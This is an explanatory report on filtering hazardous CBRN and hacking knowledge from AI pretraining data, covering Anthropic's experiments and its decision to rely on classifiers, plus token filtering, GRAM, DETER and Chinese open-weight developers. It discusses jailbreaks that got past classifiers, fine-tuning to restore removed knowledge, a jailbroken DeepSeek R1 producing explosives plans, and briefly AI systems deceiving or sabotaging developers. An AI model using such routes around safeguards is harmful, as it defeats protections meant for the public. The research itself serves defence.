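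The paper had argued that a model with a search tool adds little, since a person could use the tool directly. O'Brien also withdrew this argument, which assumed a chatbot of the kind common in mid-2025. By late 2026 O'Brien, who already knew how to program, was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock. An attacker who can find the right papers may similarly gain a lot from a model that reads them all and plans the work. Giving a filtered model hazardous information in context, which had seemed a minor weakness, may therefore be the main way around a filter.

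O'Brien thought strict filtering might work for a time, but not as models improve. A lasting solution would have to stop a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it in context, and O'Brien thought this needed new science more than larger versions of known methods. Glarou and Jaggi made some progress on preventing later learning by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, as well as filtering it out. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model that had only been filtered. Fine-tuning therefore requires more data, but the method does not address information in the prompt.

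Readers disagreed more about whether anyone was relying on filtering than about the science. O'Brien had complained that companies were treating it as a robust solution, and one reader, who had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers, asked which companies he meant. Another said the danger was small because firms that advertise filtering tend to release poor models under the name of a better one. O'Brien called that a strong claim and cited Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which had publicised its filtering of a very capable model. The second reader doubted that the weights Moonshot eventually released would match the model it was demonstrating. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering.

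Meta, Google, Mistral and Amazon have said too little about filtering hazardous knowledge to have oversold it, and OpenAI did not rely on its filter to justify releasing gpt-oss.

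## Anthropic: a positive experiment and a decision against relying on filtering

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so it can put other safeguards around them. It also tested filtering and published the results in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering cut a model's above-chance score on questions related to CBRN weapons by a third, with no significant loss in other subjects. By early 2026, however, the company had decided not to rely on filtering to prevent chemical and biological misuse.

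### Choosing a classifier

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding hazardous text:

| Method | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small model learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules about CBRN content | High |
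| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares the predictions of an ordinary model with those of one trained further on harmful text | High |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same, but the second model sees harmful examples in its prompt | High |
| FastText | Scores a document by its pairs of neighbouring words | Very low |
| Named entities | Measures how densely a document mentions listed CBRN terms | Lowest |

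The two holdout methods are based on the idea that a model trained on hazardous documents will predict similar ones better than the ordinary model does. If it predicts a document much better, the document is probably hazardous.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmless examples, it answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. The researchers then scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high:

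F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with 71% precision and 85% recall would score 0.77. The prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. The researchers left the named-entity list out of this comparison because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

These scores probably overstate how well the filtering would work on web text. One model wrote all the test documents as answers to exam questions, and web text is much messier. Hazardous text is also far rarer on the web, which would lower precision. If only one web document in a thousand were harmful, a classifier with 94% precision and recall on a balanced test would flag about 64 harmless documents for every harmful one it caught.

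Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. The researchers therefore used the fine-tuned classifier, which runs on a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model of the time. They read samples of the real documents it flagged and found the kind of CBRN content they wanted to remove. This is some evidence against frequent false alarms, but the researchers couldn't tell from flagged documents how much the classifier missed.

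Chen and colleagues also tried adding other methods to the small classifier. The named-entity list made no consistent difference. Using the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter ineffective, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt can't define harm as well as labelled examples can. If the second step only cleared documents that the first had flagged, it may also have returned too much hazardous text to the corpus. But the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* also used a second stage to clear documents and remained effective.

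### A third of the score, or three percentage points

The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of examples. They describe the models behind the main result only as medium-sized, and do not report how much text the filter removed.

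The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the above-chance reduction is:

r = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

On a thousand questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right, the filtered model 308, and a model guessing at random about 250. Filtering therefore lowered the score by under three percentage points, but removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, and the two descriptions leave very different impressions. Chen and colleagues report both scores with a range of ±0.4 points but don't say what the range represents. If it is one standard error, the true reduction in that lead could plausibly be anything from a fifth to almost a half.

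Anthropic's unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge for a filter to remove. It scored well below the 46% that a model can get on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, where the unfiltered model had more of this knowledge, the weak filter cut the full biology score by almost 12 points. But that was an above-chance reduction of 0.42, not much higher than Anthropic's.

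Nobody has shown that the same fraction would hold for a stronger model. If it did, a model scoring 88% on WMDP, as Meta's Muse Spark does on the biology part, would score 67% after filtering. That would be a large drop, but the model would still know far more than either of Anthropic's experimental models.

Like the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic's may have had some advantage on WMDP, because the researchers used WMDP questions both as the harmful examples for comparing classifiers and to measure success.

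### What the filter cost

Chen and colleagues checked for losses in prose, computer code, mathematics, MMLU overall, and its chemistry and biology questions. For the multiple-choice tests, they reported the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that remained after filtering. For prose and code, they used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and converted it so that 1 meant no change and a 2% rise in perplexity gave 0.98.

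Chemistry and biology are better tests of whether a CBRN filter removes harmless knowledge than prose and code, which rarely depend on virology. The researchers found that performance in chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive. A developer can change the threshold to sacrifice some chemistry and biology knowledge for a lower CBRN score. At the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.939, none of the harmless tests showed a significant drop.

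Mathematics scores rose at some filtering thresholds and fell at others. This variation was probably noise, since there is no obvious reason a weapons filter would improve a model's mathematics. That noise would have made small losses on the test hard to detect.

The chemistry and biology questions in MMLU stop at college level, so they would not show whether the filtered model had become less useful to a virologist. The relative scores also do not show how much science the unfiltered model knew. A model this weak on WMDP may not have known enough advanced biology for filtering to cause a measurable loss.

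Chen and colleagues left to future work how much of the lost capability fine-tuning or prompts could restore. They also suggested filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months before it published the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for this model and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and "classification". The classification could have included a CBRN filter, but could equally have meant sorting pages by quality.

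A commenter in an online discussion in early 2026 made the more specific claim that Anthropic applied some CBRN filtering to Opus 4 to keep it below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, but that the model did not end up conclusively below it. Anthropic's published documents on Opus 4 do not confirm the filtering or its aim.

Anthropic requires a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It released Claude Sonnet 4 without them.

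| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's benchmark for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to people with only the internet | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3, above 0.8 indicates it |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.635 | Same |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

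In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, though every plan contained critical failures. The 2.53-fold increase was within the acceptable range, but too close to its limit for Anthropic to dismiss the risk.

The last row of the table contains the only possible sign of a filter, but the difference is too small to be evidence of one. Opus 4 scored one question lower than its predecessors' 18 out of 33, although it was generally stronger, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Anthropic described the model's performance on dangerous bioweapons knowledge as "mixed".

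These tests were also badly suited to detecting a filter's effect. Anthropic gave the model search and research tools for the knowledge tests, and participants in the planning trial could use its research tools. Tool access makes sense for estimating real risk, but the model could have looked up some of what a filter had removed. Anthropic published no scores for an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

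Anthropic did not use filtering to justify the release. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches each requirement of the standard to the company's safeguards, and filtering is not among them. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives more detail on the same safeguards, the main one being a set of Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones in real time. Anthropic also vets users who need exemptions, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, monitors black markets for them, and updates the classifiers when it finds one.

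Constitutional Classifiers come from the same research as the small model that Chen and colleagues used to filter pretraining data. Anthropic therefore applied the same technology to documents before training and to conversations afterwards, but relied on it only for conversations.

The evidence for the second use was stronger. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions, but only four got answers to all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours. Before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic tested newer classifiers on questions from its own biology planning trial, and they blocked every question.

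This method also has a drawback for scientists. When Anthropic retrained the classifiers to resist new jailbreaks, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions they blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. But a company can retrain a classifier within hours or exempt a trusted laboratory from it, whereas undoing a pretraining filter requires training the model on the missing text.

Less than three weeks after the filtering experiment appeared, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) listed classifiers and monitoring as the company's technical safeguards against biological misuse and did not mention filtering.

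### Wei's explanation

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained the decision on X in early 2026. Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided that it "wasn't the right fit". Wei acknowledged that filtering could still protect against misuse after a jailbreak or a theft of the weights, which is its main attraction.

Filters aimed only at information directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filters had mixed results. Wei thought Anthropic could have made more progress with more research, but would probably have had to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry to succeed. The company was not convinced that the reduction in risk would justify making its models much less useful to life scientists.

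Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models relied more on their own research with tools and less on what they had learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering "this kind of data as well", apparently meaning material that models look up, but this did not provide enough assurance. The company preferred Constitutional Classifiers because it could adapt them to different threats and update them against new jailbreaks.

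The explanation covered only chemical and biological weapons. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses or for research on how developers keep AI systems under control.

Some readers wondered what had changed since the encouraging results of August 2025, but perhaps very little had. Chen and colleagues tested whether a filter could lower a model's hazardous-knowledge score without lowering its other scores, and it did. Wei was asking whether filtering could make a much more capable model, with access to search tools, unhelpful to someone trying to build a weapon. A fall of 2.9 points on a multiple-choice test is a success for Chen's purpose but far from enough for Wei's.

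### Objections

O'Brien was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's experience but thought others needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. O'Brien asked how much dangerous ability was lost compared with related scientific knowledge, how sophisticated the filter was, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

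If Wei was drawing on the August 2025 experiment, some of these questions have answers. In that experiment, Anthropic trained filtered models, compared several classifiers, and used textbook-style tests. It has published nothing comparable on the broader filters, although the claim that filtering would sacrifice too much science depends mainly on them.

O'Brien also wanted to know what Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien had found that replacing them with more general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues replaced what they filtered out with data from a larger pool, but do not describe choosing extra biology. A filter that seems to damage scientific knowledge too much might therefore do less damage with better replacements.

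O'Brien said *Deep Ignorance* had reduced WMDP scores to near chance without notably harming college-level biology. That was true of the cloze test but not of the multiple-choice version. Even so, the result is better than Anthropic's, which gives some reason to think a different filter might have done more.

Another participant complained that several of Wei's points, such as the effect of tools, were predictions, and suspected that Anthropic had simply turned to cheaper methods. Wei's remark that more research could have helped suggests that Anthropic stopped before it had fully explored the idea. But the cost of small experiments is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since one estimate in the discussion put the cost of training a six-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens at about $20,000.

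The argument about tools is harder to answer. One participant asked readers to imagine a perfect filter that removed every hazardous fact and nothing else. A model with web access could still find the facts and reason about them, so its developer would need to train it not to or monitor its conversations. The participant argued that if those safeguards worked, the developer would not need the filter.

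This is a good argument against relying on filtering alone, but it assumes that the other safeguards are reliable and always present. Filtering might still help when a jailbreak gets through, particularly if the model has no search tool. It could also help if the weights were stolen, because the thief would have a model without Anthropic's classifiers but would still have to find and supply the information that filtering had removed.

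O'Brien's main reservation was that the trade-off looks different for open-weight models, which anyone can run without safeguards like Anthropic's. Developers of these models therefore can't rely on classifiers, which Wei preferred to filtering. However, the evidence that narrow filters have small effects, and that models can look things up, would also apply to open-weight models.

### O'Brien's two-model proposal

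O'Brien suggested that a company might avoid much of the loss to science by offering two versions of a model. The company would filter the pretraining and mid-training data, then make two copies of the model trained on it. The general version would go straight to ordinary post-training. O'Brien guessed that its scientific knowledge might reach the level of a first-year doctoral student, enough for more than 99% of users.

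The specialist version would be trained on the removed documents and other sensitive material before post-training. Biologists and others who needed it would have to register. A model's ability to relearn the subject is a weakness of filtering, but the proposal uses it to serve legitimate users.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and argues that training two separate frontier models would be prohibitively expensive. This objection applies only partly to O'Brien's two versions, which would share the most expensive part of training. Anthropic would still have to post-train, test and run two models. Relearning might also be incomplete, as it was in *Deep Ignorance*.

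Anthropic already gives vetted customers access to Claude without the classifiers that block biological and chemical content. By February 2026, one large life-sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). People with US security clearances could also use a government version without the classifiers. These arrangements suggest that vetting specialists is practical, which supports O'Brien's case, but they also let Anthropic serve those specialists without the expense of building a second model. The advantage of O'Brien's scheme is that someone who jailbreaks or steals the general version gets less hazardous knowledge.

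### Later Claude models

There is no sign that Anthropic has since made filtering a main safeguard. The February 2026 report, which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, lists much the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as in 2025. It mentions removing harmful data only from what customers submit to fine-tune Claude. For public safety reasons, Anthropic withheld one subsection on safeguards, so an undisclosed pretraining filter remains possible.

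Any filtering Anthropic may have done has not kept biological knowledge out of its later models. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on VCT, more than twice the human expert average. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, a later and more capable model, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if the company removed the model's safeguards. Anthropic still describes its data preparation for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in general terms, as "several data cleaning and filtering methods".

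The safeguards Anthropic chose instead have also had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing a later risk report by the company, that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where paid workers rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A pretraining filter would have stayed in effect throughout because it does not have to be switched on when the model is used, but if narrow filters are as weak as Wei described, it would have added little protection.

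## Later experiments on model size and finer-grained removal

Anthropic had doubts about filtering for very capable models and about how much useful science a filter would have to remove. Three sets of experiments in 2026 addressed parts of both problems. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. The company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed GRAM, which confines chosen knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. Glarou and Jaggi's DETER trains a model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. On most measures, filtering stayed effective or became more so as models grew, but the largest model had only five billion parameters, and none of the experiments measured weapons knowledge.

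### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dropping whole documents is wasteful when only a small part of each one is unwanted. For example, an article about hydroponic farming may mention E. coli in a single sentence. A document filter must either discard the useful information about farming or let the model train on that sentence. Rathi and Radford found that such mixed documents are common. Only about 23% of the educational web pages in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical.

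The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, rather than testing on weapons knowledge, because the models they could train were too small to know enough about weapons for a loss to be measurable. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable topic. They applied it to Google's Gemma 2 9B and used Claude to pick out about 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

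Running this over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89. They then either masked the flagged tokens or replaced them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filter by training models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less. Their largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes. The largest token-filtered models scored slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and showed no noticeable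 drop in other subjects.

Developers may not need token-level labels to use the method. A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens. Using these coarser labels would help with weapons knowledge, for which an autoencoder may not have suitable features. Timing mattered more than the type of label, as starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. This is a reason not to rely on filtering during mid-training alone.

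### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford report that replacing medical tokens caused a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000-fold in their 1.8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. To calculate this, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss on medical text against the computation used to train them. The relationship is roughly a power law:

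loss ≈ k × compute^(−α)

They used the curve to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's medical loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's computation divided by that amount, so a slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size. In medicine, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good as an unfiltered one with about 22 million. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million.

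The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure apparently depends on extending the curve beyond the models that were trained. A large slowdown can also reflect a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation rises. If α were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the computation would cut loss by 11%. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then mean 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19% higher loss. Token filtering would raise loss by about three times as much, although its slowdown is more than 200 times as large.

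An attacker needs less than 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge, because the attacker starts with a model that has already learned English and biology. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers and compared them with a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP. To catch up, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

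### GRAM: knowledge in a removable module

Token filtering still produces one model with one set of abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several versions from one training run. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), trains the model on the sensitive text but steers most of what it learns from that text into separate weights.

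Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a small extra block, or module, for each sensitive subject, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if the developer has deleted it. What happens in a training step depends on the label of the text:

- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The training procedure always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time, half the time in the main experiments.
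- On general text, the training procedure always updates the shared weights. About one time in five, a randomly chosen module takes part too, so that the model learns to work with modules present or absent.

Updating the shared weights less often on sensitive text keeps the knowledge better contained, but it makes the model somewhat worse overall.

The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared each model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. The score is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model had completed when it predicted the same kind of text equally well. A score of 0.5 means halfway through training, and 1 means no difference between the two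 models.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. It seemed to remove the most at first, but when the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, most of what MaxEnt had suppressed returned. GRAM came close to filtering on both measures, and it produced all five versions in the comparison from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

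The adapters removed knowledge at least as well as GRAM and are simpler. An adapter is a small set of weights that a developer trains on the sensitive text and attaches to an already filtered model, much as in O'Brien's proposal for a specialist version. GRAM was better when the researchers switched on several subjects at once, and when they discarded half the labels. In the second test, the score for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because unlabelled sensitive text went into the filtered model's general training. With GRAM, a module that has specialised in a subject seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. But the researchers discarded labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the documents that look least hazardous, so GRAM's advantage might be smaller in practice.

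### GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing the training text with the model. Their published scores for the removed subjects fell steadily:

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
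| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more about specific subjects, so they lose more when a subject is removed from the training data.

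The fall in the fine-tuning columns is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same 500,000 tokens per subject at every model size. That was about 20% of the text on each subject in the smallest unfiltered model's training data, but only about 0.2% of that in the largest's. An attacker with a larger model could use more text.

The averages also combine very different results for each subject. These models kept virology, so the scores cover only cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, the score was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Removal therefore worked far better for Lisp, an unusual programming language, than for cybersecurity, the subject closest to a real hazard. General text on computing presumably teaches a model much of what it needs to predict security papers. If Lisp also accounts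 for most of the improvement with size, the trend for hazardous subjects is weaker than the average trend in the table.

A score of 0.42, even if read as a 2.4-fold slowdown, is not comparable with Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold figure. Roland and colleagues compare a model with earlier points in a single training run, while Rathi and Radford compare a model with smaller ones that had completed their training.

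### DETER: training against the subject

DETER starts with ordinary document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, and set aside the most medical quarter of that text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the set-aside text less likely. The ordinary steps helped repair any damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

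They compared seven ways of suppressing the text, and this simple reversal worked best. The results also depended on whether the optimiser, the software that turns errors into weight changes, kept separate records of past updates for the two kinds of step. With shared records, the models did much worse on biology. They also seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

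The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The researchers applied RMU to models they had already filtered.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
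| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, where it had a 20-fold advantage over document filtering, DETER barely affected the model's predictions of general text and made its answers to biology questions only a little worse than filtering did.

These amounts of text are still very small. If a paper runs to 10,000 tokens, 2.09 million tokens is about 200 papers, while about ten were enough to overcome document filtering alone. DETER's advantage over token filtering shrank on medical questions, where the two methods performed about equally well by the end of a longer attack, although DETER had been much slower to reach the target on medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and did not test every way an attacker might modify it.

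### Does filtering get stronger as models grow?

Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, both found that before any attack, larger filtered models fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts. But in their summary of the GRAM experiments, Roland and colleagues note that larger filtered models still perform better on the removed subjects than smaller ones do. An attacker cares about this absolute performance, not the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models.

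The fine-tuning results are more mixed. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing document filtering took slightly less text as models grew, falling from 0.13 million tokens to 0.10 million. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to undo either filtering or unlearning. In Roland and colleagues' study, however, fine-tuning on half a million tokens hardly helped the largest filtered models catch up with unfiltered ones.

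Much of this difference probably arises because the two studies measured recovery against different unfiltered models. Glarou and Jaggi's had trained on educational web pages, and the attacker had to predict medical journal papers as well as that model did. Some of the attacker's early gains may have come from learning how such papers are written. Roland and colleagues' unfiltered model had already trained on millions of tokens from the test's sources, which made it much harder to match. Neither study measured how much text someone would need to restore a dangerous skill.

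### Medicine in place of weapons

Medicine is a convenient substitute for weapons knowledge because small models can learn some of it and the web is full of it. Weapons knowledge is much rarer, so a filter might need to remove less text, but a classifier would have fewer training examples. It is also harder than medicine to distinguish from ordinary science, because a step in making a weapon may look like routine chemistry. Roland and colleagues used real virology and security papers, but they measured how well models predicted the papers, not whether the models could help anyone misuse the information in them.

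The greater precision of token filtering could also be a drawback. It keeps the biology surrounding a removed passage, which is useful to biologists but also gives a capable model more information from which to reconstruct what is missing. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from scattered phrases on English pages. They acknowledge that filtering might become less effective again beyond a certain model size, as models learn more from the few examples that get past the filter or that they look up.

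The results weaken the claim that greater size alone defeats filtering, but they provide little evidence about a model that can plan an investigation, read the literature and work out what was removed. The models tested were too small to reason well about science, and the researchers did not give them search tools or papers on the removed subjects.

Rathi and Radford partly answer the argument about inference and lookup. They argue that a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring systems more text in which to detect misuse. This could help a company that runs its own model, but it leaves the argument largely unanswered for open-weight models.

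### Use in released models

There is no public evidence that any released flagship model uses token filtering, GRAM or DETER. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Neither Rathi and Radford nor Glarou and Jaggi report that a developer has adopted their methods, although a company could filter tokens without announcing it.

GRAM would also need more testing before a developer could rely on it. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the modules would stay separate once the model is taught to follow instructions, and they expect the method to add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited this research as a possible way to make such models safer. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights.

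## DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot: filtering by Chinese open-weight developers

The experiments with finer-grained removal used models of at most five billion parameters. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried a simpler kind of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that is close to the best closed models at programming. Moonshot removed hacking material from the later stages of training and published scores with and without the removal. Its Chinese rivals, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, mostly describe filtering as a way to improve data quality.

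### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's clearest statement about removing content concerns cultural bias, not weapons. In its May 2024 paper on V2, the company wrote that it had filtered "contentious content" out of the pretraining data to reduce bias from particular regional cultures. It linked this filtering to V2's lower scores than comparable models on the moral questions in MMLU, which it said reflect American values. Few developers have tied a filter to a specific loss in this way, although DeepSeek reported no comparison with an unfiltered model that would confirm the link.

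DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It said it had raised the share of mathematics and code, added languages and removed duplicates, and did not mention hazardous science or hacking. For V4, in 2026, it said it had removed machine-generated and templated web pages and favoured long documents such as scientific papers. Favouring papers probably increases the amount of dual-use science in the corpus, because most of it appears in papers.

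When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it disclosed that safety training had made the model refuse some factual questions in Chinese. Without that training, it said, R1 would have scored above 70% on one test instead of about 64%. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that fine-tuning could remove its protections. The company tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and 1,120 questions of its own. It rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, but much better when a "risk control system" screened conversations using keywords and a second model.

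Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without that system. The tests also count unsafe answers, so a model that knows a lot about pathogens but declines to discuss them would pass. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for risks including cyberattacks and self-replication. The company did not publish the results.

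### Qwen

The Qwen team has come closer to describing a safety filter. In its first technical report in 2023, the team wrote that it scored training documents with several models, including some that identified offensive or inappropriate content. For Qwen3 in 2025, it built a system to label more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to choose and mix the data.

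A team that has labeled its text by field and safety already has much of what it needs to build a weapons filter. It could, for instance, remove every virology document with a poor safety score. But the report does not define "safety" or say how much text the label excluded. Qwen3Guard, a set of moderation models that the team released later in 2025, gives some idea of what the team means by the word. Its categories include violence, sexual content, personal information, suicide and politically sensitive topics. Instructions for making weapons come under violence, but a paper on reconstructing viruses would not clearly fit any category.

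In 2024, the Qwen team tested how often Qwen2 gave harmful answers about illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy. The Qwen3 report contains no tests of whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Outside test results give little sign that anyone removed the relevant biology. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, Qwen3 Thinking scored highest on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

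### What Chinese rules require of training data

China regulates training data more directly than most countries, but its rules are mainly about things other than filtering weapons knowledge.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information and work to make the data accurate and diverse. Their services must not produce content that incites subversion, threatens national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not directly govern people abroad who download a model's weights. But a company that offers a chatbot in China and publishes the same model abroad has good reason to prepare one training corpus that satisfies the regulator.

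A standards committee known as TC260 turned these duties into numbers in February 2024, and a national standard has since taken over much of its document:

- A developer samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.
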